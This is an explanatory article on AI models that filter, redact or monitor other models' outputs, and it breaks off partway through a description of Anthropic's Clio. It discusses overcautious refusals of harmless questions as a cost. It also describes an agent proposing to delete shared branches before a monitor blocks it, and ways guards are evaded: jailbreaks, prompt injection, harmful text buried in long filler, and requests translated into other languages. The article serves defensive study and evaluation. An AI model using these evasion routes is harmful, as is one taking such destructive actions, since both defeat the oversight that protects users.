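# Failure modes when one AI model filters or rewrites another model's outputs

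## What a mediating model does and how its errors are counted

Many products that use large language models, the text-generating programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, contain more than one model. An upstream model answers the question or carries out the task. A mediating model may then block, shorten, reword or grade the output, or remove details from it, before it reaches the person or program that uses it. Companies add mediating models to stop dangerous answers, protect private data, make long material readable and keep software agents from doing damage. The mediating model is usually a language model too, and it makes its own mistakes.

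A single request can pass through several mediating models. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent, a language model that can run commands on a computer, to "clean up old branches", meaning outdated parallel versions of a software project. Before acting, the agent (the upstream model) writes a chain of thought, the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before it answers. The developer can read only a reasoning summary of that text, written by a different model. The agent then proposes a command that would delete branches from the team's shared server. A monitor compares the command with the request and blocks it, because the developer may have meant only the branches on one laptop. The monitor tells the agent why, and the agent tries something narrower. When the agent finishes, it writes a report, and an output classifier checks the text for forbidden subjects as it streams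 out. If the classifier flags the report, the developer gets a notice instead.

The branch request comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which adapts it from the company's log of agent incidents. Such monitors are now in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that on several plans the monitor's check would replace the user's approval of the agent's actions.

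### Gates, transformers and monitors

The upstream model turns an input x into an output y = f(x). The mediating model takes y and some context c, such as the user's request, a written policy or the earlier conversation, and returns z = g(y, c) to the downstream recipient.

In a gate, z is either y unchanged or a notice that something was withheld. The usual gate is an output classifier, also called a guard model, which labels text as allowed or not. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) formally defines a guard as a computable function of the prompt and the output that returns 1 to block and 0 to pass. A production classifier has to decide while the upstream model is still generating the reply. The classifier described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) first reads the prompt alone, then reads the reply in small batches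 as it arrives, each time together with the prompt. Its predecessor judged the reply without the prompt, which is weaker because some replies look harmless when read without the question.

When a classifier blocks a response, the calling program gets a normal response whose stop reason is "refusal", usually with the policy area that set off the classifier, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. The refusal can arrive before the first word or partway through a reply, and the developer should discard any partial reply. The program can usually send the same request to another model. Designers must also decide whether the gate lets content through (fails open) or blocks it (fails closed) when the classifier crashes or returns gibberish.

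A transformer (here unrelated to the neural-network architecture) changes the text. A redactor removes or generalizes sensitive details and passes on the rest. Summarizers, translators and rewriters read the whole of y and produce new wording throughout. The reader of z often has no copy of y to check it against. Reasoning summaries are an extreme case. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that no setting returns the raw chain of thought, and that the model doing the thinking never receives the summary. In compaction, a model-written summary replaces an agent's long working history, so the reader of z is the agent itself, which continues its work from the summary.

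Monitors judge actions or reasoning. The formal version from Amer and colleagues takes the actions so far plus the next one and returns a value, and a value of 1 stops the program. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tests a monitor called AlignmentCheck, which gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions and prompts it to judge whether the latest action pursues a goal the user did not set. A live monitor sends its verdict to the agent, as in the branch example. Abbasi and colleagues instead score finished sessions, and an alert goes to a human analyst, who can find a hijacking but can no longer prevent it. A judge model, which grades or ranks outputs, also produces a verdict, and often only another program reads it.

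### Why a language model does the job

Fixed rules are predictable and take little compute. Amer and colleagues note that a very simple program can check text for a finite list of banned phrases in one scan, without error. But a word list doesn't account for context. A toxicology lecture and a poisoner's plan share much of their vocabulary, and a harmful instruction can avoid every word on the list.

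*StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of misbehaving agents, compares a pattern-matching guard with a language model acting as judge. The guard caught 86% of the rogue runs but also flagged 78% of the harmless ones, while the judge caught 95.4% of the rogue runs and flagged 5.6% of the harmless ones. That rule set may have been a poor one, since earlier work cited in the paper puts pattern-based guards at 30 to 60% false alarms, but even 30% is several times the judge's rate. Anthropic says it uses a model as its monitor so that the monitor assesses what a command would actually do, whatever the command looks like.

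A mediating model's ability to read meaning also exposes it to prompt injection, in which a model obeys text that it should only have processed. A language model receives its instructions and the material it must process as one run of text, and nothing inside the model reliably marks where the instructions end and the material begins. Amer and colleagues cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which distinguishes this problem from older injection attacks, where the software that executes the commands can itself enforce the boundary between instructions and data. When the planted text reaches an agent through a web page, an email or some other tool result, researchers call the attack indirect prompt injection.

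A mediating model is constantly exposed to this because it must read text that it did not write and has no reason to trust. Like other language models, it can also invent details, refuse a task that touches an unpleasant subject, or be swayed by a confident explanation.

### False positives and false negatives

To count a filter's mistakes, someone first has to label each item as acceptable or unacceptable. A false positive is an acceptable item that the filter blocks, and a false negative is an unacceptable item that it lets through. Writing TP and TN for the correct blocks and correct passes, and FP and FN for the two kinds of mistake, the rates are:

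false negative rate (FNR) = FN / (TP + FN)

false positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN)

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors, calls the same quantities the "miss rate" and "false alarm rate". A false positive occurred in June 2026, when a writer asked Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest public model, "What is protein?" The safety filter responded by downgrading the conversation to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The same question soon got a normal answer.

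Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which to block text. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text, so an operator can always make one error rate look good by letting the other get worse, for example by blocking everything to eliminate false negatives.

Reading one rate alone can also hide what went wrong. In an experiment from *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), two text-only guards blocked none of 100 harmful prompts that arrived in a form they could not read. They also blocked none of 200 harmless prompts sent the same way. A reader who saw only the first result might blame the guards' judgment, but they were letting everything through because of how the system fed them prompts. When given plain text, the same guards blocked harmful prompts more often than ordinary harmless ones, by 87 and 80 percentage points.

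Measured error rates depend on labels, which can be wrong or missing. The smaller version of the classifier in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) missed 9.5% of harmful items by the benchmark's labels, but 3.1% after labelling mistakes were corrected. The lower figure is the developers' own, though they were not lenient throughout, since they counted 97% of the false positives as real errors. The problem is worse in live use, because operators can inspect what a filter blocked but nobody labels what it let through, so its misses mostly stay unknown. The team behind *Bielik Guard* (2026), a Polish safety classifier, ran several filters on real user input but had people label only the texts that at least one filter had flagged. Harmful texts that every filter missed were not counted, so the team could not report what share of harmful texts the filters caught.

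### When harm is rare

Neither rate accounts for how common harmful outputs are, though this largely determines what share of blocks are correct. If a filter with a 5% false negative rate and a 1% false positive rate screens 1,000,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are harmful, it catches 950 of the harmful outputs and misses 50. It also blocks 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Of its 10,940 blocks, 950 are correct, or about 9%.

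The general formula gives the precision, meaning the share of blocks that are correct, when a share π of the outputs is harmful:

precision = π(1 − FNR) / [π(1 − FNR) + (1 − π)FPR]

For the filter above, per million outputs:

| Share of outputs that are harmful | Harmful outputs caught | Harmless outputs blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
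| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |

The filter is the same in every row. Assuming that its alarms are trustworthy because its error rates are good is the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), another monitoring benchmark, tries to avoid this fallacy by computing precision for traffic in which 8% of cases are bad. At that rate, none of the models it tested had both few misses and good precision.

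Published tests tend to use attack shares near the top of the table. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or misbehaving agents and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86% of the test samples. None of the evaluations varied that share. The team's own detector ranked a random attack above a random harmless session about 88% of the time, but they calculated that its precision would be only 7.6% in traffic with 2% attacks, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Changing the proportion of tricky harmless sessions moved the precision between 3.9% and 11.7%.

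Live traffic shows the same drop. On real Polish user input, two broader filters that *Bielik Guard* used for comparison had precisions of 11.4% and 31.6%, against 77.7% for Bielik Guard itself. *Baszta* (2026), a later paper on Polish classifiers, used test sets that were 43.7% and 100% harmful, where a broad filter with a high alert rate scores well. *Baszta* treats each result as correct for its own traffic, so a ranking of filters on one kind of traffic may not hold on the other.

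When harm is rare, precision depends more on the false positive rate than on the miss rate. If the filter in the worked example missed nothing, its precision would rise only from 8.7% to 9.1%. If its false positive rate fell to 0.05% instead, it would wrongly block about 500 outputs, and roughly two-thirds of its blocks would be correct. Rates that low are achievable. Cunningham and colleagues report that their system flags 0.05% of production traffic, counting both correct and incorrect flags, while the earlier system flagged 0.38%.

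### Fidelity

A model that rewrites text is judged on fidelity, the extent to which the new text keeps what the original said. It makes an error when it omits, adds or changes something important. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, a study of summaries for newborns leaving intensive care, checks each field of the record for these three kinds of error. It counts an omission when the summary lacks a fact in the chart, an unsupported assertion when the summary states something the chart lacks, and a contradiction when both cover the point but disagree.

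Additions can be small and plausible. *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* gives an example in which a psychiatrist briefly noted that the patient's family doctor was going on vacation. The model that rewrote the note added that this "may impact their ongoing care". The psychiatrist may have thought so too, but it was not in the note.

Changing a single word can be enough to count as an alteration. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, found a Danish version of a science question in which a shorter stopping distance had become a shorter stopping time. A model that solved the English question failed the Danish one. Even a correction counts as an alteration if the reader cannot tell that it happened. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) gives the example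 of a model that summarizes a document claiming that 2+2=5 as a study confirming that 2+2=4. The summary misreports the document, although its arithmetic is correct. A faithful summary would report the claim and could add a separate note that it is false.

How often such errors occur depends on the task, but one hospital study gives a sense of scale. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) had physicians check 356 draft notes that a model wrote from recorded visits in 2024. Omissions appeared in 18% of the notes and invented content in 11.5%. Another 9.3% contained something from the visit that the model had got wrong or attributed to the wrong person, such as a spouse's anxiety medication listed as the patient's. About 5% of the notes had an error that a physician rated as a serious risk if left uncorrected. The model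 was summarizing a conversation, not another model's output. The physicians had also been present at the visits, so they could notice omissions that readers of mediated text would usually miss because they haven't seen the original.

Evaluating a redactor requires counting both false negatives, such as a name left in the text, and false positives, such as a harmless date removed. Removing the date may also make the passage hard to understand.

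Mediating models fail in four main ways:

- They leak, when content that they should have held back reaches the reader or can be worked out from what does.
- They refuse, when they block harmless text or decline to process text because of its subject.
- They distort, when the text they pass on no longer means what the original meant.
- They are open to being swayed, when the text under review steers the verdict or the rewrite.

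## Output classifiers: harm they miss and harmless text they block

Anthropic has published unusually complete figures for two generations of output classifiers meant to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the second.

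### From a written policy to a blocked reply

The work starts with a plain-language policy that Anthropic calls a constitution. It lists forbidden subjects, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and related permitted ones, such as high-school chemistry. A language model without safety training then writes requests on these subjects and replies to them. Because the model writes each text to fit a known entry in the policy, nobody has to label the texts by hand. Software creates more examples by translating and paraphrasing the texts and by adding known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model past its safeguards. The team mixes in ordinary harmless conversations and trains a language model on all of it.

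Sharma and colleagues found that including the permitted subjects improved detection of attacks by over 40% with false positives held fixed. A classifier that confuses homework with weapons work needs a high threshold to keep false positives down, which lets more attacks through.

The trained classifier produces a score after every token (a word or part of a word). The score p_t estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, given the first t tokens. With a threshold θ, the rule is:

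block the reply if p_t > θ at any position t

When that happens, the system stops the reply and shows nothing further. In the first generation, a separate classifier also checked the user's prompt before the model began to answer.

### Moving the threshold

Qwen3Guard, a family of open guard models from Alibaba, shows the trade-off with the model held constant. It sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe, and the operator decides whether "controversial" counts as unsafe (the strict setting) or safe (the loose one). Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, tested both settings, for a version that judges finished text and a version built for streaming. Their results on texts of 256 words give these error rates:

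| Qwen3Guard version | Setting | Harmful texts missed | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished text | Strict | 12.1% | 15.3% |
| Finished text | Loose | 43.5% | 3.6% |
| Streaming | Strict | 15.4% | 21.5% |
| Streaming | Loose | 48.6% | 10.6% |

In the finished-text version, going from the strict setting to the loose one cuts false positives by three-quarters but more than triples the misses. The right setting depends on the application. A children's homework app could reasonably use the strict setting, and a tool for police analysts could reasonably use the loose one.

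Sharma and colleagues chose their thresholds by first limiting false positives. They allowed a rate of at most 5% on single questions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and at most half a percentage point above the unguarded model's rate on longer WildChat conversations. They also limited false positives on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. Within those limits, they chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks, so the miss rate depended on how many false positives they allowed.

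Without such a budget, an early prototype built to withstand paid attackers refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A later version refused about 1.74% and resisted the same kinds of attack better. Changing the threshold alone couldn't have achieved both, because refusing less traffic that way would have let more attacks through. The team had also expanded the list of permitted subjects and the training data, and better training can reduce both missed attacks and refusals of harmless text.

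### Judging a reply before it is finished

Most products show text as the model writes it. Holding back each reply until the classifier has checked all of it would be safest, but users would have to wait at an empty screen, which is a serious drawback for a chat or coding assistant.

Judging an unfinished reply complicates training, because the labels describe whole exchanges. Suppose two replies open with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training pushes the score towards 50% throughout the shared opening, although nothing in the opening is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each position t a weight in training:

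w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ_s exp(z_s)

Here z_t is the classifier's raw score, averaged over the last 16 tokens, and the sum runs over all scored positions in the text. Positions that look harmless get almost no weight, so the classifier can rate the shared opening as harmless without penalty. A position confidently scored as harmful in a harmless text gets a large weight and a heavy penalty.

The penalty has to be heavy because a streaming classifier can raise a false alarm at any token. If a harmless reply has 1,000 tokens and each one carries an independent 1-in-100,000 chance of a false alarm, about 1% of such replies will be cut off. Real scores at neighbouring tokens are not independent, but a single high score can still end a reply. Averaging over 16 tokens means the score has to stay high for a stretch before the system acts.

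A streaming classifier can also permanently stop a reply just before a sentence that would have made clear that the text was harmless. A classifier that reads the finished reply could use that sentence.

An output classifier cannot take back what the user has already read. An application may delete the partial reply from the screen, but the user may have copied it, and a program receiving the text may have acted on it. Delays in the surrounding software let more text through. During Anthropic's paid attack programme, one participant appeared to have found a jailbreak that worked on nearly every question. Sharma and colleagues traced the harmful output to a software error that delivered up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged the reply.

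Published success rates can hide the same problem. In tests on stored attacks, Cunningham and colleagues graded the harm in the complete reply but counted the attack as stopped if the classifier flagged any point in it. An attack could therefore count as stopped when the flag came in the last paragraph, after the user had read everything before it. The researchers note that their method may underestimate the attackers' success.

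Streaming may also reduce accuracy. In the table above, Qwen3Guard's streaming version makes more errors of both kinds than the finished-text version at each setting, though the two also differ in other ways. Sharma and colleagues compared two designs for their output classifier. The more accurate design had the model give its verdict as a word, but they used the other, which adds a small scoring layer to the model, because it made streaming simpler.

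### Harm buried in long text

Developers train and test guards mostly on short passages, while a reasoning model can produce thousands of words in one output. To measure the effect of length, Chen and colleagues took short texts labelled safe or unsafe from 17 existing test collections. They placed each one at the start, at the end or somewhere in the middle of neutral Wikipedia text, with total lengths from 256 to 32,768 words. To avoid adding harmful filler, they first discarded any Wikipedia passage that at least one of several guards flagged. This produced 30,400 test texts.

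The test covered 15 guards, counting strict and loose settings separately. On average, the guards caught 73% of the harmful texts at 256 words and 23% at 32,768 words. The share of harmless texts correctly passed fell by only 1.3 percentage points. Most guards drifted towards calling everything safe as the text grew, and an operator who watched only for false alarms would not have noticed the decline in detection.

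| Guard | Harmful texts caught, 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words | Harmless texts flagged, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 20.1% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% | 4.8% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% | 1.8% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41.5% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
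| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% | 43.1% |

A classifier's scores on short texts are a poor guide to its scores on longer ones. WildGuard beats GPT-OSS-SafeGuard at 256 words but catches almost nothing at 32,768, partly because about 40% of its answers at that length were not usable verdicts and the team counted them as wrong. In a live product, the effect of an unusable verdict would depend on whether the system fails open (lets the text through) or fails closed (blocks it).

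Guards do worse on long text partly because of the length itself, but much more because the harmful part becomes a tiny fraction of the text. The team separated the two effects with a second set of texts, in which they repeated the harmful passage to reach the target length instead of adding Wikipedia text. For the 13 underlying models, using the strict setting where there was a choice, the share of harmful texts caught fell from 85% to 68% with repetition and from 76% to 25% with Wikipedia filler.

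The team then measured attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier part of a text affects a language model's next step, in six of the guards. When the guards gave their verdicts, their attention on the harmful passage was three to five times lower at the greatest text length than at the shortest. The gap between their scores for "unsafe" and "safe" also shrank. A further test supports the explanation that guards miss harm because they attend to it less. When the team let the guards attend only to the harmful passage, the share caught rose from 48% to 70%. It fell to 24% when the guards could attend only to an equal amount of random filler, so the improvement did not come from shortening the text.

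An obvious remedy is to cut a long text into pieces, check each one, and flag the whole text if any piece fails. Chen and colleagues used pieces of 64 to 512 words, choosing the size by the length of the text and by whether it was a prompt or a reply. On their own test set, the F1 score for harmful text, which falls with both misses and false alarms, rose from 65 to 82 on average across the six guards. Some of the improvement is specific to weak guards, since PolyGuard, which already handled long texts fairly well, gained almost nothing on average over five test sets. Cutting text up also uses more computing and gives a guard more chances to raise a false alarm, and harm spread thinly over several pieces may look harmless in each. The team also tried a method that uses less computing and sharpens the attention of selected parts of the guard. Its average improvement was a little over half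 as large.

These tests are artificial, since few real replies consist of one dangerous paragraph surrounded by encyclopedia text. But the decline persisted, at 33 to 41 points, when the team replaced the filler with real chat logs, computer code or Chinese text. The team tested only open guards, most of them small, and did not test Anthropic's classifiers, so we can't infer from these results how far those decline.

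### Requests in other languages

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested whether the language of a user's request changes a guard's verdict on an agent's action. Their guards are monitors that see both the request and the agent's actions. The researchers took 1,220 labelled actions from simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks, and translated only the user's request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. The agent's work, the proposed action and the correct answer stayed the same, so any change in a guard's verdict was due to the language of the request or to chance.

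To measure how often verdicts change by chance, the researchers also gave the guards the English requests with trivial changes in spacing, and in six other English wordings. They collected 489,000 verdicts from 19 guards. Among the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters (a rough measure of a model's size), translating the requests changed more verdicts than altering the spacing did, by 1.5 percentage points for French, 3.1 for Turkish and 4.4 for Amharic. Rewording the requests in English had less effect than translating them.

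Whether a guard missed more attacks or blocked more harmless actions depended partly on its size. Every significant rise in missed attacks came from a guard with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The worst affected, Nemotron Nano 9B, caught 54% of unsafe actions when requests were in English and 7.4 points fewer when they were in Amharic. Open guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters kept catching attacks, but several blocked more harmless actions, by up to 5 points. A company that serves Amharic speakers could therefore see more missed attacks or more blocked harmless actions, depending on the guard, and tests in English would not reveal either problem. Size is only a rough predictor, however. TS-Guard, a specialised model with 7.6 billion parameters, blocked more harmless actions in three of the five languages. ShieldAgent, also specialised, changed 12% of its verdicts on Swahili requests,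 and its false positives went down.

The strongest models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, showed no significant change in either error rate. Gemini gave the same verdict on all 3,660 paired checks even when the researchers removed the user's request, so translating the request could not change its verdicts. This makes Gemini robust in this test, but a guard that ignores the request could fail when an action is safe only because the user asked for it. The researchers did not run Claude Sonnet 5 on Swahili or Amharic, so the evidence that the strongest models are robust in those two languages comes from Gemini alone.

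Averages understate how much blocking some users would experience. TS-Guard blocked 12% of the steps in a task that began with a request for a highly rated hotel in Paris, but 92% when the request was in Turkish. Long requests that listed several tasks in order caused many of the other large swings. Demirkiran and Ernstberger acknowledge that their margins of error are probably too narrow because the whole test contains only 58 distinct requests.

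The choice of guard matters more than an extra 5 points from a change of language, because many of these guards already make larger errors in English. In English, Gemini wrongly blocked 1.2% of harmless actions and Claude Sonnet 5 blocked 7.2%, while Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.8 27B each blocked about a third.

### What Anthropic's classifiers cost

In automated tests, the first generation of Constitutional Classifiers cut the share of successful jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Sharma and colleagues found that adding the classifiers increased computing by 23.7% and refusals by 0.38 percentage points. They measured refusals on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, so the increase amounts to about 19 conversations. In its announcement of the system, Anthropic said this increase was not statistically significant.

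Cunningham and colleagues then built three more systems. The first used the classifier that reads prompt and reply together, which was harder to evade but needed 50% more computing. The second put a smaller classifier in front, so that the larger one read only the exchanges the smaller one flagged. The third used a linear probe for the first check. A probe is a simple formula that computes a score from the internal numbers a model already produces while writing its reply. It needs thousands of times less computing than even a small separate model.

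The probe can flag exchanges on weak evidence because it does not refuse anything by itself. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the decision used both the probe and a separate classifier. The system refused 0.05% of traffic, which is fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges the probe flagged. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this to passing a doubtful request to a manager instead of turning the customer away.

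| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and reply | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is large. If the first generation added 23.7% to the computing needed to run a model, 3.5% of that is a little under 1%, which fits Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1%. The ranking by vulnerabilities is less certain. Attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the first system, two in the second, five in the third and one in the last, and the last three counts are too small to rank the newer systems against each other.

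Refusals fell by about a third, from the 0.073% that the table gives for the first-generation design to 0.05%. Anthropic reports an 87% drop because it compares 0.05% with the earlier figure of 0.38%. The two figures for the old design differ because Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it with different component models and a new threshold, whereas the 0.38% came from the original 5,000 conversations. The final system refuses slightly more than the two designs just before it but uses much less compute.

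A refusal rate of 0.05% is one refusal in 2,000 queries. An ordinary user who sends 20 queries a day would get about one refusal every hundred days, if refusals were spread evenly across users. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, including any that should have been, so the rate of mistaken refusals may be lower. The 1% computing overhead also affects users through prices or slower service, but it is hardly noticeable.

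Even when attackers get past a filter, the answers they obtain may be less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two methods of evading the first-generation classifiers on a set of graduate-level science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% correctly, but only 32% with one method and 49% with the other. The wide gap between the two methods worried the team because it suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

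### Blocked scientists and delayed models

Refusals affect some users more than others. Sharma and colleagues ran their chemical-weapons classifiers on two sets of harmless chemistry questions. The classifiers flagged 1.5% of the questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 26% of those from GPQA, which contains graduate-level questions. A chemist asking questions like those in GPQA would have been flagged about one time in four, even though the filter rarely interfered on average across all users. Beginners can be affected too, as the protein question to Claude Fable 5 showed.

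The team thinks its classifiers did not understand advanced chemistry well enough to separate harmless questions from dangerous ones. Larger classifiers generally flagged fewer harmless chemistry questions while catching the same share of attacks, which supports this explanation and suggests that the problem will shrink. But reducing these errors conflicts with saving compute. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe, the component that uses the least compute, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, though the second stage can overrule it in the finished system. They suggest writing training examples near the boundary between permitted and forbidden requests, and using data closer to real traffic.

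Neither paper measures a classifier for hacking, where harmful and legitimate uses are harder to separate. A security engineer testing whether a flaw in the company's server is exploitable may need the same working attack as a criminal. The replies to the two can be identical, and then even a better classifier could not tell them apart from the text alone. A developer could apply a looser filter to verified professionals, but would then rely on the verification to keep criminals out.

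A classifier's misses can do more harm as models become more capable, and this concern affected Anthropic's commercial releases in November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. In a passage quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Amodei discloses that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models until it can improve its misuse classifiers, which he writes were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause has delayed some launches. It is separate from the delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, which Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO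 reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* was mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment.

It is unclear from the quoted passage whether the classifiers missed too much harm, blocked too much harmless text, or both. Anthropic could have reduced the misses by lowering the thresholds, as its 44% prototype did, but the released model would then have refused much ordinary work. Anthropic's decision to wait suggests that no available threshold balanced the two errors acceptably for the new models.

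## How redactors and filters leak what they were meant to hide

Unlike an output classifier, which either passes a reply or withholds it, a redactor passes on most of the text, and a reader can often infer the missing details from those that remain. Companies use redactors when they need a text's content without its private details, for example when staff send questions to an outside AI service or when an AI developer studies how people use its chatbot.

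### Three ways to redact

In pattern matching, software searches for strings with a fixed form, such as email addresses and phone numbers, and replaces each with a label. In entity tagging, a small model trained to recognize the names of people, places and organizations replaces those names with labels. In rewriting, a language model is instructed to restate the whole passage without identifying details.

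The table shows what each method might do to an invented request.

| Method | Text that comes out |
|---|---|
| None | Dr. Ilse Marchetti (ilse.m@example.org), the only children's surgeon at Dunmore Bay Hospital, wants advice on telling her ex-husband, the mayor, that she has started chemotherapy. |
| Pattern matching | Dr. Ilse Marchetti (EMAIL), the only children's surgeon at Dunmore Bay Hospital, wants advice on telling her ex-husband, the mayor, that she has started chemotherapy. |
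| Patterns and entity tagging | Dr. PERSON (EMAIL), the only children's surgeon at ORGANIZATION, wants advice on telling her ex-husband, the mayor, that she has started chemotherapy. |
| Rewriting | A specialist at a small-town hospital wants advice on telling a former spouse, who holds local office, about a serious illness. |

Suppose a text describes a surgeon in Dunmore Bay who used to be married to the mayor. Pattern matching leaves her name in place. Entity tagging removes it, but anyone in town who knows whom the mayor was married to can still identify her. A rewritten version is vaguer, though a colleague would probably still recognize her. If a country has 5,000 specialists in small-town hospitals and one in 1,000 of them has a former spouse in local office, only five people fit the description. The combination of details identifies her even though each one is ordinary, and neither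 pattern matching nor entity tagging detects combinations.

### How much each method catches

*LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ways of protecting prompts sent to an outside model. The redactor works on that model's input rather than its output, but the methods are the same. The team generated 1,300 texts from templates and marked 4,014 sensitive items in them. They counted an item as leaked if the outgoing text contained it word for word, or contained a fragment of it at least four characters long.

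| Method | Personal details in prose | Passwords and keys in settings files | People described without being named | Company code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | 81.2% | 52.1% | 100% | 90.5% |
| Patterns and tagging | 15.3% | 31.8% | 95.0% | 58.5% |
| Patterns, tagging and rewriting | 13.9% | 31.6% | 94.1% | 55.8% |
| All three, with simple requests answered on the user's own computer | 0.6% | 6.4% | 43.6% | 31.3% |

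Pattern matching alone caught every email address but no personal names. With tagging added, 12% of personal names and 26% of organization names still got through word for word, and organization names that resembled ordinary nouns were the hardest to catch. About 80% of employee numbers also leaked because the off-the-shelf detector had no pattern for their format. After the team added one, none leaked. A company that knows the format of its own identifiers can therefore fix some leaks with little work.

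Rewriting added little. It reduced word-for-word leaks in code from 43% to 30% but raised word-for-word leaks of passwords and keys from 16% to 21%. The rewriting model was small (about 3 billion parameters), and a stronger one might do better.

The low figures in the last row come mostly from text that never left the computer. A small local model answered 94% of the requests containing personal details, and each of those counted as zero leakage. It could handle only 38% of the code requests, and the leak rate for code stayed at 31%.

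### People described without being named

Agyemang and colleagues use the term "implicit identity" for cases like the surgeon's, where a role or relationship identifies someone. Matching fragments of text is a poor way to measure this kind of leak, because a rewrite can hide the person while sharing words with the original, or identify them while sharing none. The team therefore used Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, to judge whether each redacted text still identified the same person or organization. It classified 95% of the texts as still identifying after pattern matching, 95% after tagging and 100% after rewriting.

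Those percentages represent 19, 19 and 20 out of 20 texts. A result of 19 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 75% to nearly 100%. The judge also had the list of hidden details, which makes recognition much easier than it would be for a stranger. It answered yes for only 19 of the 20 unredacted texts. The test included no texts with the identity actually removed, so a judge that almost always answered yes would have produced the same figures.

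The experiment therefore can't establish how often redaction fails on implicit identity. Agyemang and colleagues' explanation is more persuasive than the numbers. One of their texts concerns a finance chief whose wife works at a competitor. The rewriting model changed this to a senior executive whose spouse works at a competitor. It kept the relationship because the request is about that relationship.

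### Privacy against usefulness

A redactor could protect the surgeon completely by reducing her request to "Someone wants advice on giving a former partner bad news." But the advice she got back would leave out the illness and the risk that a mayor's private life ends up in the local paper.

Agyemang and colleagues measured this loss by having a model answer the original and redacted versions of each prompt, then having a judge model pick the better answer. The judge preferred the answer to the original for 78% of the prompts with personal details and 80% of those with passwords and keys, on 50 prompts each. A judge from a different model family preferred the answer to the original for 75% of 20 prompts. The researchers call the loss modest. That may understate it, since answers to the redacted prompts won only about one comparison in five, but a preference does not show how much worse the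 losing answer was.

Rewriting can also destroy the question. The system discarded a rewrite if fewer than 70% of the technical terms survived, and sent the tagged version instead. It discarded 1.4% of the rewrites of ordinary prose with personal details, and 16.5% of the rewrites of text that revealed identity implicitly. So rewriting failed most often on the texts that pattern matching and tagging could not protect.

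The trade-off is much easier when the recipient doesn't need to answer the person. Someone counting how many people ask a chatbot for medical advice needs only the topic of each conversation, so a model can remove nearly everything else. The best published results for model-based anonymization come from this kind of work.

### Clio's four layers

Anthropic built a system called Clio to learn what people use Claude for without having staff read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe four privacy layers:

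1. A small model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user asked for. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, locations, phone numbers and other personal details. The researchers call the attribute that it extracts a facet.
2. Software groups conversations whose facets have similar meanings. Clio discards any group, or cluster, with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
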